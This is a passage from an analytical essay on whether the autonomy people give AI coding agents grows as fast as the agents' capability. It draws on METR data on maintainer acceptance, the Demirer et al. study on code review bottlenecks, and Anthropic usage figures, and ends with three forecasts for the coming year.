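Between the first and last models, released about 15 months apart, the test-based horizon doubled every four months, while the maintainer-based horizon doubled every seven and a half months. If the series had ended with GPT-5, the maintainer-based horizon would not have grown. METR's 95% interval for the difference between the two doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, which METR considers too wide to take seriously. Most of the benchmark's tasks are short, so the fitted curves rely on extrapolation.

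From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely changed, but many rejections shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality. This fits the 2025 study's suggestion that progress on these "softer" goals may keep a similar pace to progress on core functionality but lag behind it. A constant lag would leave the doubling time unchanged. METR adds that the outcome may depend on whether AI judges can provide useful training signals for qualities that tests can't score.

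Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI argues that tests taken from real pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change, not every valid solution. Among the 27 issues in METR's sample, maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

More recent models may behave differently, but METR had published no newer comparison of this kind in its *Notes* by mid-November 2026. A new benchmark could supply one. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks on which a solution passes only if it has none of the faults that a maintainer would consider a hard stop. Cognition, which sells a coding agent and so has an interest in the results, reports that even the most capable models struggle. Scores for successive models on a test like this would show whether acceptance is catching up.

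### Checking and the rest of the production chain

If checking and fixing an agent's work takes a third of the time a person would need to do it from scratch, as it did for the passing submissions in METR's 2025 study, that limits the total amount of work a person can check, though not the length of any single task. Someone who did nothing else for an eight-hour day could check and fix at most 24 hours' worth of human work, however capable the agents were.

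Epoch AI estimates that days on which Codex contributors produced at least 24 hours' worth of work became about eight times as common between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If so, checking the work on those days probably took less than a third of the time a human would have needed to do it, which suggests that the time needed for checking isn't fixed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happens at later stages of software development. They used public activity on GitHub, a site where many developers store and share code, and Microsoft's internal records of who uses which AI tool. For each of more than 100,000 developers, they compared activity after the person adopted a tool with a similar developer's activity one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

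They then followed the effect from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions that developers publish. The middle column gives the effect of agents that work alongside the developer, and the last column adds autocomplete and agents that work unattended.

| Output per developer | Agents working alongside the developer | All AI tools combined |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% | about +1,630% |
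| Files changed | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +20% | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with work by a person. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Below 1, the inputs are complements, so that more code is of little use without more review. If output at one stage grows by a factor A and the human work at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

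[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, which give ρ = −3. Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by a factor of 1.43. Quadrupling it gives 1.56, and eight times as much code gives 1.58. As the amount of code grows without limit, the factor approaches the cube root of four, about 1.59.

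As the first stage's output keeps doubling, the next stage's output levels off, so the ratio of the next stage's output to the first's falls towards zero and the two curves diverge. This holds for any σ below 1, as long as people remain necessary somewhere and their effort doesn't grow.

However, the estimate of 0.25 comes only from autocomplete, which helps people write lines of code. When Demirer and colleagues applied it to agents, it predicted much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than they observed. They attribute the difference to agents also doing part of the work at those later stages, such as opening a pull request when working unattended. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, and that the gap between writing and shipping code may narrow as AI takes over more of them.

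Developers tend to adopt tools when they are busy, which could inflate the measured effects. The study checked this with Docker, a tool for packaging software that contains no AI, and found that its adopters' commits settled about 23% higher. That is far below the 109% for agents, but close to the 20% gain in releases. The estimate for releases is also less certain than the one for commits because fewer developers publish releases.

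Exercised autonomy can rise without more software being released, as when a developer leaves an agent alone for an hour and never reviews the result. The review bottleneck more plausibly gives developers less reason to delegate, because if reviewers are already behind, a second agent's work adds to the queue. Users may not keep up with the extra software either. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from at most 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

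Research may have the same structure. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, from July 2026, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. This gain is large, but the increase in merged code may overstate it several times over.

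### Growing trust

Users who come to trust agents could let them work autonomously for a larger fraction of their time horizon. The main evidence is that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve about twice as often as beginners, though that may partly be because users inclined to auto-approve are more likely to keep using the product.

Demirer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of developers' growing experience from the effect of better models. They looked at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, who therefore had about the same amount of experience at any given time. The effect on their commits levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the model behind it did not change, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute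 the growth mainly to better models. They also cite a study of the code editor Cursor, whose users sent 44% more messages to its agent each week after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly for more complex tasks.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. But the measures differ, since one is a count of commits by early adopters and the other is the duration of the longest one in a thousand turns. Both findings could be true if people immediately give a new model more work but only gradually leave it alone for longer. The comparison with autocomplete is also weak evidence about trust, because accepting a suggested line takes much less trust than leaving an agent to run.

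In the June 2026 survey of Claude users, people with a higher share of automated sessions reported that AI could do more of their work. Anthropic offers two explanations. People who hand over whole tasks may learn what the model can do, or people who already think it is capable may hand over more. Only under the first explanation would handing over tasks cause exercised autonomy to grow further.

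Trust may also depend on how much the user knows. Respondents with at least 15 years of work experience gave lower estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could do than people in their first year, by about ten percentage points. Respondents most often named judgment and knowledge of the context as things AI would never be able to do. If this reflects real differences in the work, more experience with agents won't make these people delegate everything.

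### Chat, Cowork and Claude Code

People can delegate different amounts to the same model depending on the product. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report compared Claude Code with the company's chat and Cowork products, using the Index's five-point autonomy rating and labels for what each conversation produced.

The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and the gap appeared in 26 of 31 types of output. For scripts and code snippets, it was 0.53 points. For comparison, the average rating in chat rose by only 0.03 points between November 2025 and February 2026.

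About two thirds of the 0.37 points (roughly 0.25) came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The other third came from a different mix of outputs, since people use Claude Code more often for work that leaves many choices open. Blog posts and articles are a clear example of greater delegation. People make similar requests for them in Claude Code as in chat and Cowork, but the median conversation that produces one takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session contains a single human prompt.

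Better models explain only part of the autonomy gap between Claude Code and Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. Claude Code used Opus, Anthropic's more capable model line, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations that used Sonnet, the mid-sized line, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product likely matters more than the underlying model.

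That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't fully support it, because people choose which product to open. Someone who wants to discuss a draft will probably use chat, and someone who wants a finished file may use Claude Code. Part of the 0.26 points could therefore come from users' intentions. Assigning similar people at random to one product or the other would separate the effect of the product from the effect of their intentions.

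The product effect is mostly a one-time gain for each person. If everyone moved from chat to Claude Code and nothing else changed, the average rating would rise by up to 0.37 points and then stop. Exercised autonomy can grow faster than capability while people are moving, but later gains would need more product improvements, such as automatic approval or better tools for checking the work.

### Organisations and newcomers

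Companies' habits can also affect the level of autonomy without affecting its growth rate. If ordinary companies always follow OpenAI six to twelve months behind, as the comparison by Johnston and colleagues suggests, and autonomy doubles every four months, their agents' autonomy is between about a third and an eighth of the level at OpenAI but doubles just as fast. The growth rates differ only if the lag changes.

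Training can shorten the lag between what agents are capable of and the autonomy they exercise, as it did in OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments, and fixed workflows can lengthen it. A one-time restriction, like those OpenAI placed on its agents in the summer of 2026, lowers the level of autonomy once and affects its growth only around that date.

New users affect the average in a similar way. If the number of users doubles every quarter, half of all users at any moment joined in the past three months. If new users delegate less than experienced ones, which may not be true in Codex, they lower the average by the same proportion every quarter, so its level is too low but its growth rate is correct. The average falls further behind experienced users only when user growth speeds up, as it did for Claude Code in early 2026. When growth slows, the average catches up even if nobody changes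 their behaviour. With the earlier auto-approval figures of 20% for new users and 40% for experienced ones, it would rise from 30% to at most 40%, which is less than half a doubling.

Reliance on AI can also distort the evidence. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described a trial of how much AI speeds up developers. Newer models sped them up, unlike those of early 2025, but some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the trial. If the people who depend most on agents avoid studies that would take the agents away, those studies will underestimate how much people delegate.

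### Three predictions for the next year

People who expect use to catch up with capability point to the unused capability that Anthropic calls a deployment overhang. The overhang implies that trust and tools lag behind the models and can improve without a new model. On this view, people would delegate longer tasks even in months with no major release, and the same users would intervene less often on tasks of the same length. Autonomy would grow faster than the time horizon until little unused capability remained, and then slow to the same rate.

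The opposing view is that people will always have to check the work. Demirer and colleagues make this case most clearly, although they expect the bottleneck to move. If checking permanently limits autonomy, agents would produce more code and run more often in parallel, but the length of unassisted work that people accept would grow slowly. A year from now, OpenAI's researchers would still intervene in more than half of successful four- to eight-hour tasks. Maintainers would accept the same or a falling proportion of code that passes tests, and releases would grow much more slowly than commits.

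The word "always" is a weak point in this view, because Anthropic's monitoring of its research agents is already almost entirely automatic. If automatic review becomes good enough for whole projects, people will have less to review and the limit will rise. If it misses the errors that the agents make, somebody will still have to read the code.

A third possibility is that capability and use increase each other. Agents that do more research help to produce better models, and people then delegate more to those models. The jump in commits after Opus 4.5 supports the claim that people delegate more to better models. On whether agents' research speeds up progress, METR's *Notes* describe a July 2026 paper that models whether such feedback in AI research could be strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. If so, the curves for both capability and use should get steeper, first at the AI companies,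 and use should rise in steps after each release.

The next table applies the three views to the median Codex user's largest monthly request, which was about two and a half hours in May 2026. The growth rates are illustrative. The horizon doubles every four months in the first two rows and every three months in the last.

| View | Growth of the horizon by May 2027 | Growth of the largest request | Median largest request |
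|---|---|---|---|
| Use catches up (k doubles) | × 8 | × 16 | 40 h |
| Checking holds use back (k falls by two thirds) | × 8 | × 2.7 | about 7 h |
| Each pushes the other (k constant) | × 16 | × 16 | 40 h |

The first and last rows give the same usage figures, so we can't distinguish them using logs from Codex or Claude Code. Distinguishing them requires a capability measure that still works for the strongest models. It would also help to follow the same users for a year and record how often they accepted the result without stepping in, for tasks of each length.
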